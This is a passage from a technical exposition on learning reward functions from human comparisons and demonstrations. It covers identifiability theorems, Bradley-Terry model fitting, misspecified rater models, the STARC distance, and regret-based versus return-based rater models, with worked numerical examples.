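These losses are small. Skalse and colleagues also consider a learner that observes the exact return of every trajectory. Even this learner cannot detect shaping when the starting potential is zero. If it observes noisy comparisons instead of exact returns, the only other thing it cannot determine is the constant k.

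### Why errors carry information

Suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, have returns of either (2, 1.5, 0) or (2, 0.5, 0). A perfect rater, who always picks the outcome with the higher return, ranks A above B and B above C in both cases. A logistic rater with β = 1 produces different labels.

| Comparison | Returns (2, 1.5, 0) | Returns (2, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 82% |
| B over C | 82% | 62% |
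| A over C | 88% | 88% |

The difference matters when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose a system can choose either B for certain or a gamble with an even chance of A or C. The gamble's average return is 1, so B is the better choice if its return is 1.5 and the worse one if it is 0.5. If a perfect rater only ranks the three outcomes, the learner can't tell which choice is better, however many labels it collects.

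The logistic rater's mistakes are informative because they become rarer as the gap in reward between the two options grows. Skalse and colleagues call this cardinal information, which tells us the sizes of the gaps, whereas perfect comparisons give only ordinal information, the ranking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the same distinction from utility theory to prove that perfect comparisons of summed reward can fail to identify the best behaviour.

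Theorem 3.10 bounds which changes to the rewards leave a perfect rater's ranking of fragments the same. In every environment, the ranking stays the same if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, or if the rewards of impossible steps change. It always changes if the rewards of possible steps change order, or if one of them moves to or from zero. Whether other changes affect the ranking depends on the environment. For example, if A, B and C each end the task in one step and C's reward is zero, the ranking stays the same under any change that keeps their rewards in order and C's at zero, such as lowering B's from 1.5 to 0.5.

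A perfect rater's comparisons can reveal the ratio between two rewards when fragments are long enough to combine rewards. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the smaller action twice has a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the larger one once, so the rater is indifferent. That tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards and leaves only their overall scale unknown.

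Theorem 3.11 shows that a perfect rater's ranking of complete trajectories does not resolve any of the ambiguities left by Theorem 3.9, and does not determine the overall scale. The theorem allows for further ambiguities, which exist in some environments.

A rater's errors reveal the size of the gaps between returns only if the error rate depends on those gaps. A rater who errs on one comparison in ten, whatever the gap, picks A over B, B over C and A over C 90 per cent of the time under both sets of returns, so the errors don't show which set is correct.

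The amount of noise also matters when labels are limited. At β = 1, the rater picks B over C 82 per cent of the time if B is worth 1.5 and 62 per cent if it is worth 0.5, and a couple of dozen comparisons would usually be enough to tell which is true. At β = 10, the rater picks C by mistake about once in three million comparisons if B is worth 1.5 and about once in 150 if it is worth 0.5, so the learner would need about 450 labels to be fairly confident which value is right. At β = 0.1, the rater picks B 53.7 or 51.2 per cent of the time, and telling these frequencies apart would take well over a thousand labels.

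A perfect rater can supply cardinal information if the questions involve chance. In Theorem 3.12, raters compare lotteries, which assign probabilities to complete trajectories, and always pick the one with the higher expected return. Their choices determine the reward function up to shaping with equal starting potentials, a positive scale and the rewards of unreachable steps. In the example, the learner would vary the probability p of getting A rather than C until the rater was indifferent between the lottery and B. B is worth 1.5 if this happens at p = 0.75, and 0.5 if it happens at p = 0.25. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) suggests lottery choices as one way to collect cardinal information for language models, and reports that training on cardinal feedback produced models that people preferred. Using lotteries replaces the assumption that errors follow a known formula with the assumption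 that raters choose by expected return.

### Which ambiguities leave the best behaviour unchanged

| Theorem | What the rater compares | What the labels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments, with logistic errors | Rewards of impossible steps |
| 3.9 | Complete trajectories, with logistic errors | Shaping with equal starting potentials; rewards of unreachable steps |
| 3.10 | Fragments, without errors | Scale and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and the zeros |
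| 3.11 | Complete trajectories, without errors | Everything under 3.9, scale, and sometimes more |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over complete trajectories, without errors | Everything under 3.9, and scale |

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where it collected the labels. Shaping lowers the return of all trajectories from a given state by the same amount, and a positive change of scale keeps their order, so neither changes which is best. Rewards for steps the system can never take do not matter either. The harmful ambiguity is that a perfect rater's comparisons can fix the order of returns without fixing the relative sizes of the differences between them. Logistic comparisons of fragments or complete trajectories are therefore enough to find the best behaviour, but perfect comparisons of fragments sometimes are not.

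If the environment changes, for example because someone unlocks the cellar, the robot can take steps whose rewards the labels never constrained, and what it does there depends on the rewards the learning algorithm happened to assign to them. Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations in this situation. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. Rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure have the same average as 5 for each, so a person deciding whether to take the action behaves identically under both, and an observer cannot tell which rewards the person has. If the success rate rises to 90 per cent, the averages become 9 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from such behaviour could imply any average for an action whose chances have changed. A rater who compares trajectories sees whether the action succeeded, which removes this ambiguity.

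### What the theorems assume about raters

For logistic comparisons, the results rest on five assumptions about the rater:

- The chance of a mistake follows the logistic curve exactly.
- One value of β, known to the learner, applies to every comparison.
- The rater judges by return, adding up the rewards with the same discount rate that the learner uses.
- The rater sees everything in a trajectory that affects its reward.
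- The rater compares every pair of courses again and again, making errors afresh each time, so that the learner knows the exact frequency of each choice.

If β is unknown but positive and the same everywhere, the learner gets only the scale of the rewards wrong.

A β that varies between comparisons is worse than a constant one. Suppose the true returns of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the rater has β = 1 when comparing A with B, 2 when comparing B with C, and 1.5 when comparing A with C. The log-odds are then 1, 2 and 3. These add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires, so the labels don't reveal that β varied, and a learner that assumes β = 1 infers returns of 3, 2 and 0. If it can choose either B for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C, it chooses B, because it values B at 2 and the gamble at 1.8. Under the true returns, the gamble is better,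 since it is worth 1.2 and B is worth 1. Some variation among raters seems likely, because Xing's estimates of β differed widely between people.

When raters miss part of what happened, their labels don't reflect the return of the actual trajectory. If a cleaning robot sweeps rubbish under a rug and the video doesn't show it, the rater judges a trajectory in which the room is clean. The learner then assigns a high return to sweeping rubbish under the rug, and even unlimited labels of this kind would only reinforce the error.

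Developers rarely collect repeated labels for the same pair, and a rater who saw a pair twice might remember the earlier choice. A reward model instead estimates the choice frequency for a pair by pooling its labels with those for other pairs that the model treats as similar. The estimate then depends on which pairs the model treats as similar, whereas the theorems don't rely on any notion of similarity. Researchers have also proposed that raters might evaluate behaviour by rules other than its return, and those rules lead to different rewards from the same labels.

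How far a slightly wrong formula leads the learner astray is a separate question, which the theorems do not address.

### An unknown link function

Suppose the learner no longer knows that the curve is logistic. It knows only that some increasing link function F turns differences in return into probabilities, and that the same F applies to all pairs:

P(X over Y) = F(G(X) − G(Y)).

A higher frequency still means a larger gap, so the labels determine the order of the gaps. Their sizes depend on F. Take returns of (2, 1.5, 0) with logistic errors, which produce the frequencies of 62, 82 and 88 per cent from before. Returns of (2, 1.2, 0) fit the same frequencies under a different curve:

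| Comparison | Frequency | Gap if B is worth 1.5 | Gap if B is worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 82% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| A over C | 88% | 2 | 2 |

The gaps are in the same order in both columns, so an increasing curve can pass through either set of points. The curve for the last column rises slowly up to a gap of 0.8, then steeply to 1.2. A rater who barely notices small differences but notices most larger ones would fit this curve, and such behaviour is not strange.

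Suppose the system must choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives a 70 per cent chance of A and C otherwise. The gamble is worth 1.4, so the system should take B if B is worth 1.5 and gamble if B is worth 1.2. No further labels on these three pairs would show which choice is right.

The labels still show whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. Raters pick B over C more often than they pick A over B, so B's return is further from C's than from A's. B's return is therefore above the midpoint of the other two, which makes B better than the gamble whatever the link function is. Returns of (2, 0.5, 0) for A, B and C would have produced the opposite pattern, so the learner can rule them out.

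Three outcomes are too few to measure the gaps in reward between them. If there were many outcomes between C and A, the learner could look for a series in which raters pick each outcome over the previous one equally often. Equal frequencies would mean equal gaps in reward. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that with three or more answers and sufficiently rich data, the labels fix the rewards up to a scale and a constant for each question, even when the link function, which maps reward gaps to choice frequencies, is unknown. But this method works only if the same link function applies to every pair. If a rater pays closer attention to some questions than to others, equal frequencies can correspond to unequal gaps.

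### When the Bradley-Terry model does not hold

Real labels may not fit any set of scores under the logistic formula. Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model anyway, and the fitting procedure always returns scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what those scores represent. They start from the dataset and don't assume that raters have scores in mind.

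Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that an entry in the dataset has question x, winning answer y and losing answer y′. The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that the dataset compares. The left side is the odds that y beats y′, so the condition requires these odds to be a ratio of two numbers, one belonging to each answer. The score is then the logarithm of h. For three answers that raters compare with one another, this amounts to the rule that log-odds must add up.

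If each question in a dataset has only two answers, the condition holds for any frequencies strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, because the gap between the two answers' scores can always be set to match the observed frequency. An exact fit to such data is therefore not evidence that raters follow the formula. A reward model is constrained only because it must score answers to thousands of questions with a single set of parameters.

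Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of generating data that always satisfies the condition. For each question, draw the winning answer from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answer independently from another, p₋. The fitted score is

r(x, y) = ln(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

up to a constant for each question. An answer that is three times as common among winners as among losers scores ln 3, about 1.1. A developer could produce such data without any raters, by labelling everything from a strong language model as the winner and everything from a weak one as the loser. The Bradley-Terry model would fit perfectly, and the score would measure how much more likely the strong model was to write an answer. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that the scores represent anyone's values.

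When someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one, the two share most of their text, so they are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data, but the exact-fit condition can hold without independence. They also note that independence is difficult to test in data as complex as text.

When no scores fit exactly, training with unlimited data finds the scores whose predicted frequencies are closest to the real ones, as measured by the average KL divergence over pairs, weighted by how often each pair is compared in the dataset. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs the developers chose to compare as well as on the raters.

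A rater who errs on one comparison in ten picks A over B, B over C and A over C 90 per cent of the time each, which gives log-odds of about 2.2 for every pair. No set of scores can fit all three, because the log-odds for A over C would have to equal the sum of the other two. The best-fitting scores therefore depend on how often developers ask about each pair. If they ask about all three equally often, the scores are about (3.3, 1.6, 0), with B exactly halfway between A and C. If they ask about A and B a tenth as often as the other pairs, the scores become (2.5, 1.9, 0), and the system ranks B above an even chance of A or C. If they ask about B and C a tenth as often, the scores become (2.5, 0.6, 0), and the system ranks the gamble above B. B's true return doesn't affect these results, provided it lies between those of A and C.

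Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with known scores for 16 items. They trained one set of models on comparisons that followed the Bradley-Terry model. For another set, they altered the choice probabilities so that no scores fitted exactly, but kept the closest-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the original data and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered data. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered data. With enough altered data, the learner came close to the closest-fitting scores but still predicted the choices badly. The experiment could not test whether those scores are close to what a rater values, because the altered data came from a formula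 rather than from a person with values.

The choice of pairs also matters when the Bradley-Terry model holds but labels are limited. Two score functions may agree on nearly all the training comparisons but disagree about the answers the system will later judge. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure, connectivity, which is low when this can happen. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following answers. Models trained on SHP ranked 78.4 per cent of the test pairs correctly, against 74.8 per cent for models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety. SHP had about 18 times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF, even though its models put smaller gaps between the scores of answers. Models trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2 per cent, with lower connectivity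 than SHP but larger gaps. The datasets differ in many other ways, so these results can't isolate the effect of connectivity. The correct rankings in the test also came from another reward model, so the percentages measure agreement with that model and not with people.

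## Raters who depart slightly from the assumed model

No rater follows a formula exactly, so it matters how far a slightly wrong formula can mislead a learner that relies on it. Skalse and colleagues left that question open. Two of them, Skalse and Abate, studied it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) for people who demonstrate behaviour rather than compare it, and worked out which departures each of three standard formulas tolerates. That paper and later ones found that a learner can assume an almost correct formula and still infer the opposite of what the person values. These worst cases depend on extreme rewards or on near-indifference, and only some of them also apply to comparisons.

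### When a wrong model does no harm

A behavioural model is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. Here the behaviour it returns is the probability of each action in each state. The learner assumes a model f, while the person follows a model g. If the person's true reward function is R*, the learner sees g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_h that would explain it:

f(R_h) = g(R*).

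Whether a difference between f and g matters depends on how close R_h has to be to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards, both for the environment in which the person acted. The strict standard requires R_h and R* to rank all possible behaviours in the same order. The loose standard requires them to agree only on which behaviours are best. The model f is robust to misspecification with g, by either standard, if four conditions hold:

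- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent by that standard.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also equivalent, so the learner would succeed if the person did follow f.
- f can produce every behaviour that g can produce, so the learner never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g are different.

The first condition is the main requirement. The second rules out success by luck, where f cannot distinguish two very different reward functions but g happens never to produce the behaviour that would reveal this.

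These conditions lead to a simple test. If f satisfies the second condition, it is robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is a function that replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave exactly as f predicts for somebody with equivalent values. For example, a wrong β passes the test, because it changes only the scale of the rewards that the learner infers.

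A model can therefore tolerate departures by the rater only if behaviour reveals something that the learner does not need, such as the scale of the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in general in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### What three standard models tolerate

The optimal model assumes that people take only the best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best average return still available after taking that action. The entropy-maximising model assumes that a person maximises return plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their choices random. One reason to use this last model is that people avoid plans that are easy to get wrong. For instance, someone might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing a connection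 would delay them by more than the faster route would save.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best behaviour right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any in which every action has some chance and the best actions have the highest | A wrong β |
| Entropy-maximising | Some, with no simple description | A wrong α |

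Optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best, so the optimal model tolerates no departure from it. Even when people do act optimally, the model cannot recover the whole ranking except in the smallest environment, which has one state and two actions.

Departures from the Boltzmann-rational model matter much less if the learner only needs to identify the best behaviour. Suppose a person chooses among actions A, B and C, each of which ends the task, with returns of 2, 1.5 and 0. With β = 1, the model predicts that they pick A 57 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 8 per cent. Suppose they actually pick A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The learner infers that A is worth 0.69 more than either B or C, and that B and C are equal. It correctly identifies A as best, but it ranks an even chance of A or C above B, although B is worth 1.5 and the gamble is worth 1.

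The learner can be wrong about β and still get the whole ranking right, but it can't be wrong about anything else. The error may differ between people with different values, but it must be the same in every state. If β varied from state to state, the learner would still find the best actions but could get the rest of the ranking wrong.

### A wrong discount rate

All three models also contain a discount rate and a description of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate show that none of them is robust to an error in either, even if the learner only needs to find the best behaviour.

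Suppose a person turns down 1 point now for a reward of 2 points two steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 points to them now, so they prefer to wait. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5, and is given the value of the immediate option, infers that the later reward x satisfies 0.5² × x > 1, so x must exceed 4 points. If the learner later has to choose between that reward and 3 points, both available immediately, it picks the reward, which is worth only 2.

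The learner would still have made the right decision in the original choice, because at a rate of 0.5 a reward of more than 4 is worth waiting for. This holds for Boltzmann-rational people in general. The learner chooses rewards that reproduce the person's behaviour under its own discount rate, so the actions it ranks highest are the ones the person takes most often. If the system then plans in the same environment with the same wrong rate, the two mistakes cancel and it finds the best behaviour. Skalse and Abate's result covers the case where both reward functions are evaluated with a single discount rate, and there the mistakes no longer cancel. This would happen if a developer learned the rewards with one rate and then trained a system with another.

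The right discount rate is hard to find because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Much behavioural research also suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward loses value quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. No single γ describes someone who discounts this way. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting would be equally sensitive to errors.

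In 2023 they expected that a nearly right discount rate would lead to nearly right conclusions. Their framework could not test this because, in it, two reward functions were either equivalent or not, with no measure of how close they were.

### Measuring the error

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no standard with a distance. The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards would be misleading because it doesn't reflect how the rewards rank behaviours. Multiplying every reward by a million produces a distant list with the same ranking. If the rewards are very small, reversing their signs also reverses the ranking, yet the two lists are close together.

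They therefore use a distance called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". It ignores three changes that never affect the ranking. These are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards.
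2. Rescale it so that its squares sum to one.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all behaviours in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

For a single choice among three answers, the first step amounts to subtracting the average return. Returns of (2, 1.5, 0) become (0.83, 0.33, −1.17), and returns of (2, 0.5, 0) become (1.17, −0.33, −0.83). The second step shrinks both lists by the same factor, and the distance is 0.28.

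The distance is useful because it limits regret. Suppose a system switches to a behaviour that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high as its current one. The true return it loses, as a share of the gap between the best and worst behaviours, is at most a constant times the distance. Some switch of this kind always loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. In the example, a learner that infers (2, 0.5, 0) when the truth is (2, 1.5, 0) would give up B for an even chance of A or C, losing half a point out of a possible two.

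With this distance, f is robust to g to within ε if the inferred reward function is never more than ε from the true one, along with conditions like the earlier ones. For the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models, this holds exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that never moves a reward function by more than ε. Skalse and Abate also describe which functions t qualify. Each can apply any amount of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, plus one further change of limited size. In the corrected formula from their long paper, which covers ε below 0.5, the limit is

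S × sin(2 arcsin ε),

where S is the size of the reward function after the first step, the square root of its sum of squares. For small ε this is about 2εS.

If the person who values A, B and C at 2, 1.5 and 0 behaves as if B were worth 1.2, they pick the three actions 63, 28 and 9 per cent of the time instead of 57, 35 and 8. The distance between the two reward functions is 0.08, so this person is within an ε of 0.1.

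Skalse and Abate call their conditions opaque, and developers would probably struggle to check them. The conditions require raters to act exactly as the assumed model predicts for people with slightly different values. Raters who hurry or habitually favour long answers may or may not meet this requirement, and the only way to find out is to work out what the learner would infer from their behaviour.

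### Nearly right models of the environment

The 2024 results contradict the earlier expectation about discount rates. If the assumed rate differs at all from the person's, none of the three models guarantees a distance below 0.5, provided that actions make some difference to which state comes next. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. Their formula gives 0.71 for orthogonal reward functions, so 0.5 is a smaller error than they suggest, but still a large one.

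To see how a tiny mistake can have this effect, suppose the delivery robot from the previous section can go straight to the customer for 5 points or go through the hall, earning 0 on entering and 10 on delivery. A person with a discount rate of 0.9 values the hall route at 9, which is 4 more than the direct route. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the hall route 98 per cent of the time, and the learner can infer the gap of 4.

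Now suppose the learner assumes a rate of 0.89. Write e for the reward for entering the hall, l for the reward for going on to the customer and d for the reward for the direct route. The learner can choose any rewards that satisfy

e + 0.89l − d = 4.

One solution is e = 899, l = −1,000 and d = 5. At a rate of 0.89, the hall route is worth 899 − 890 = 9, as it should be. At the person's own rate of 0.9, it is worth 899 − 900 = −1, so the direct route looks better by 6 points.

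This solution is absurd for a robot whose real rewards are about 10. At a rate of 0.9, the inferred gap between the routes is 4 + 0.01l, so l would have to be below −400 to reverse the choice. If the learner considered only rewards between −20 and 20, the gap would be wrong by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some restriction on the set of possible reward functions might avoid their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. Their theorem still rules out a guarantee that covers all reward functions, but a learning algorithm biased towards moderate rewards would be unlikely to produce this solution.

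A wrong description of the environment causes similar problems. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1 point. If moves to the left earn the same amounts with the signs reversed, the agent behaves identically under both reward functions. On a dry floor, where it always moves in the direction it intends, it would go right under the first and left under the second.

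The same thing can happen however small the difference between the real environment and the assumed one. But as with the discount rate, when the difference is very small, only very large rewards can produce a serious error.

### Nearly right behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that the learner can also make the worst possible error when its model gets the discount rate and the environment right and the person's choices differ from its predictions by only a percentage point or two. A model is robust to small changes in behaviour exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce behaviours that are far apart. No model has this property if it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the rewards changes behaviour only slightly. The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models are both continuous.

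The problem arises when people are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, a person who values A at 0.02 more than B picks A 50.5 per cent of the time, and a person who values B at 0.02 more picks A 49.5 per cent of the time. Suppose the second person has a slight habit of picking whichever option comes first, and A always comes first. If the habit adds just one percentage point, the learner infers that A is better. The inferred and true reward functions then rank the options in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1.

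Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem, because the choice frequencies depend on the gap between the rewards. Values of 10.01 for A and 9.99 for B are not small, but they produce the same frequencies as any other pair with a gap of 0.02. If the learner knew that the gap was at least 1 in either direction, the person would have to pick A at least 73 per cent of the time or at most 27 per cent. A habit would then have to shift their choices by 46 percentage points to make the wrong option look better.

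Skalse and Abate say that rewards near zero are not too concerning by themselves, because people are unlikely to have them. But inattention can look like indifference, as it does in Xing's model. A person with β = 0.01 who values B at 2 points more than A also picks A about 49.5 per cent of the time. The same small habit would reverse the inferred preference, and this time giving the person A would leave them 2 points worse off.

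### A different measure of error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) addressed the same question earlier in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that a small bias, chosen to do the most harm, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. More hopefully, they identified conditions under which the error stays bounded.

Many of their results assume strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of the observed behaviour, as a function of the rewards, curves downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The data then clearly favour one reward function, and a small change in the data cannot move the best fit far.

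In the Bradley-Terry model, this condition requires a limit on the gap in reward. If a person picks A with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent but only 0.01 when p is 99 per cent, and it approaches zero as the gap grows. If all gaps lie between −2 and 2, the curvature is at least 0.105, and a frequency that is wrong by two percentage points shifts the inferred gap by at most 0.02/0.105 ≈ 0.19. Without a limit, the error can be much larger. For example, a change in frequency from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the inferred gap from 4.6 to 6.9.

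Skalse and Abate object that Hong and co-authors did not establish whether strong log-concavity holds in typical cases. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, since several usually fit equally well. They object mainly to the use of straight-line distance between reward functions, which can be small even when the two functions recommend opposite behaviour.

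The nearly indifferent person shows how much the choice of distance matters. The true gap is −0.02 and the inferred gap is 0.02, an error of only 0.04, yet the STARC distance is at its maximum. A system that always picks the answer with the higher inferred reward would pick the worse one every time. The effect would be much smaller in language-model training with a KL penalty. If the model starts out giving both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, training would raise A's share to 50.5 per cent when it should have lowered it to 49.5. Straight-line distance is therefore informative when the size of the reward limits how far training moves the system, while STARC is the better guide when the system maximises the reward.

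Some evidence also suggests that better models of people lead to better inferences in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is compatible with the worst-case theorems, which show only that improvement is not guaranteed.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

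The general framework and the test g(R) = f(t(R)) apply to any data that depend on a reward function, including comparisons. The long paper uses error-free comparisons of trajectories as an example. But its theorems about the three standard models, about small changes in behaviour and about wrong discount rates all concern demonstrations. To draw conclusions about comparisons, we have to apply the test directly or check whether each argument still works.

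Suppose a learner assumes that raters compare complete trajectories with logistic errors and β = 1. If this model is correct, the labels determine the ranking of behaviours, so the test applies. The test shows that a wrong β is harmless if β is the same for every comparison. It is also harmless for a rater to ignore luck and credit an action with its average reward whatever the outcome, as long as the action's chances of success stay the same.

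The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates other kinds of error less well when a rater compares outcomes than when a person demonstrates behaviour. A demonstrator takes the probabilities into account before acting, so their most frequent action is the best one. But a rater who picks the better outcome more often than not in every pair can still mislead the learner about a gamble. In the previous section's example of an unusual link function, a learner that assumed logistic errors would overvalue B and wrongly turn down the gamble.

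The theorem about a wrong description of the environment covers any kind of data that redistribution leaves unchanged. It doesn't apply to comparisons of trajectories, which redistribution can change because the rater sees which outcome occurred. In the grid example, a rater who compared a straight move with a diagonal one would show which of the two reward functions they had.

Assuming the wrong discount rate can still mislead the learner when raters compare complete trajectories. A rater who compared the robot's two routes would give the learner the same equation as a person who demonstrated them, with the same absurd solution. Comparisons of single steps would rule that solution out, because discounting does not affect a single step. Discounting also does not affect comparisons of a language model's answers if the learner treats each answer as one step. The discount rate matters more when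 raters judge robots or software agents over long tasks.

The problem of near-indifference applies equally when a person chooses between two actions that each end the task. The Boltzmann-rational model of that choice is the same formula that the learner uses for comparisons, so a habit that shifts labels by one percentage point can reverse an inferred preference.

A rater's departures can also be small on average but large on a few questions. Suppose a rater follows the assumed formula on 95 per cent of questions. On the other 5 per cent, the rater values both answers equally but picks the more confident one 70 per cent of the time. Averaged over all questions, the label frequencies differ from the formula's predictions by only one percentage point. If the learner were told which questions are affected and that their answers are equally good, it would usually need about 60 labels to detect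 the bias. If it drew questions at random and could identify the affected ones only afterwards, it would need about 1,200. Without the information that the answers are equally good, it could not distinguish the bias from a real preference for confidence, however many labels it had.

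## Whether raters judge total reward or quality of decisions

The theorems about comparisons assume that a rater judges a clip of behaviour by its return, the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. This is a larger departure than those in the previous section, because two raters with the same values can give opposite labels if one judges by return and the other by decisions. When people labelled clips of a simple driving game, the model based on decisions fitted their choices better, though neither model fitted closely. A learner that assumes the wrong model can still find good behaviour in some conditions, but the rewards it infers are not the rater's.

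### Two ways to judge a clip

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a customer. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the customer adds 10 and ends the task. A coin worth 1 point lies one step behind the robot. Fetching it would take two extra steps, so the best plan is to walk straight to the customer, for a return of 10 − 3 = 7. A rater compares two clips, each two steps long. In clip X the robot walks towards the customer, and in clip Y it walks the other way and picks up the coin.

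The partial-return model adds up the rewards within each clip. That gives −2 for X and −1 for Y, so a rater who follows the logistic formula with β = 1 picks Y 73 per cent of the time.

The regret model measures how far each clip falls short of the best behaviour. Write V(s) for the highest return still available from state s. If actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

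and the rater picks X with probability

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of Y − regret of X))).

| | Clip X, towards the customer | Clip Y, away and past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
| Highest return still available at the end | 9 | 5 |
| Regret | 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0 | 7 − (−1 + 5) = 3 |
| How often a partial-return rater picks it | 27% | 73% |
| How often a regret rater picks it | 95% | 5% |

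When actions have uncertain results, the regret model scores each decision by its expected return, whatever the outcome. The regret of a step is then V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the highest expected return available if the agent takes action a in state s. For example, buying a lottery ticket that is a bad bet has positive regret even if the ticket wins.

The two models give the same labels when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided that each action in a given state has only one possible result. They can give different labels when a clip stops partway through the task, as clips of robots and games usually do.

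### What each kind of label can identify

The paper's test of identifiability concerns only the best behaviour, so it is less demanding than recovering the rewards. Suppose raters who follow some model label every possible pair of clips of a given length, infinitely many times. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount rate that best fits those labels has the same set of best behaviours as the rater's own reward function and discount rate. This must hold for every clip length and every environment.

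Under the regret model, the rater's labels are enough to identify the best actions (Theorem 3.1). The proof assumes only that the rater picks the clip with lower regret more than half the time and splits evenly between clips with equal regret, so the result doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Zero is the lowest possible regret, and a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action. The clips at the top of the rater's ranking therefore show which actions are best in each state. Any reward function that fits the labels must produce the same ranking, so it recommends the same actions.

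This result relies on the strong assumption that raters can already recognise the best behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that this is less likely where people lack expertise.

Partial return fails the test if raters make no errors and actions have uncertain results, because a ranking of outcomes does not show whether a gamble is worth taking. In the paper's example, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A regret rater's labels would show which choice is right, but only because this rater prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if the agent loses. Many people might find that hard after watching the agent lose.

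Error-free raters can also fail to identify the best behaviour when each action has only one possible result, if the clips are too short. Suppose a robot loses 2 points by leaving a building through a door, or can leave through a side room in two steps that each lose the same number of points. The side room is better if each step loses 0.5 points, but the door is better if each loses 1.5. A rater who compares single steps prefers a step through the side room to the door in both cases. Two-step clips would be long enough to distinguish these cases, but the researchers show that, for any fixed clip length, a longer detour can create the same problem.

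If the rater's errors were logistic, a learner could infer the size of the prize in the gamble. But if all clips have the same length, the labels would fit equally well with any constant added to the reward at every step, and this constant matters if the task can end after different numbers of steps. Regret labels would rule out any constant that changes which actions are best.

The last failure occurs when the learner does not know the discount rate and sees only one-step clips, which discounting does not affect. Skalse and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the learner knows the rate.

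### How people labelled clips of a delivery van

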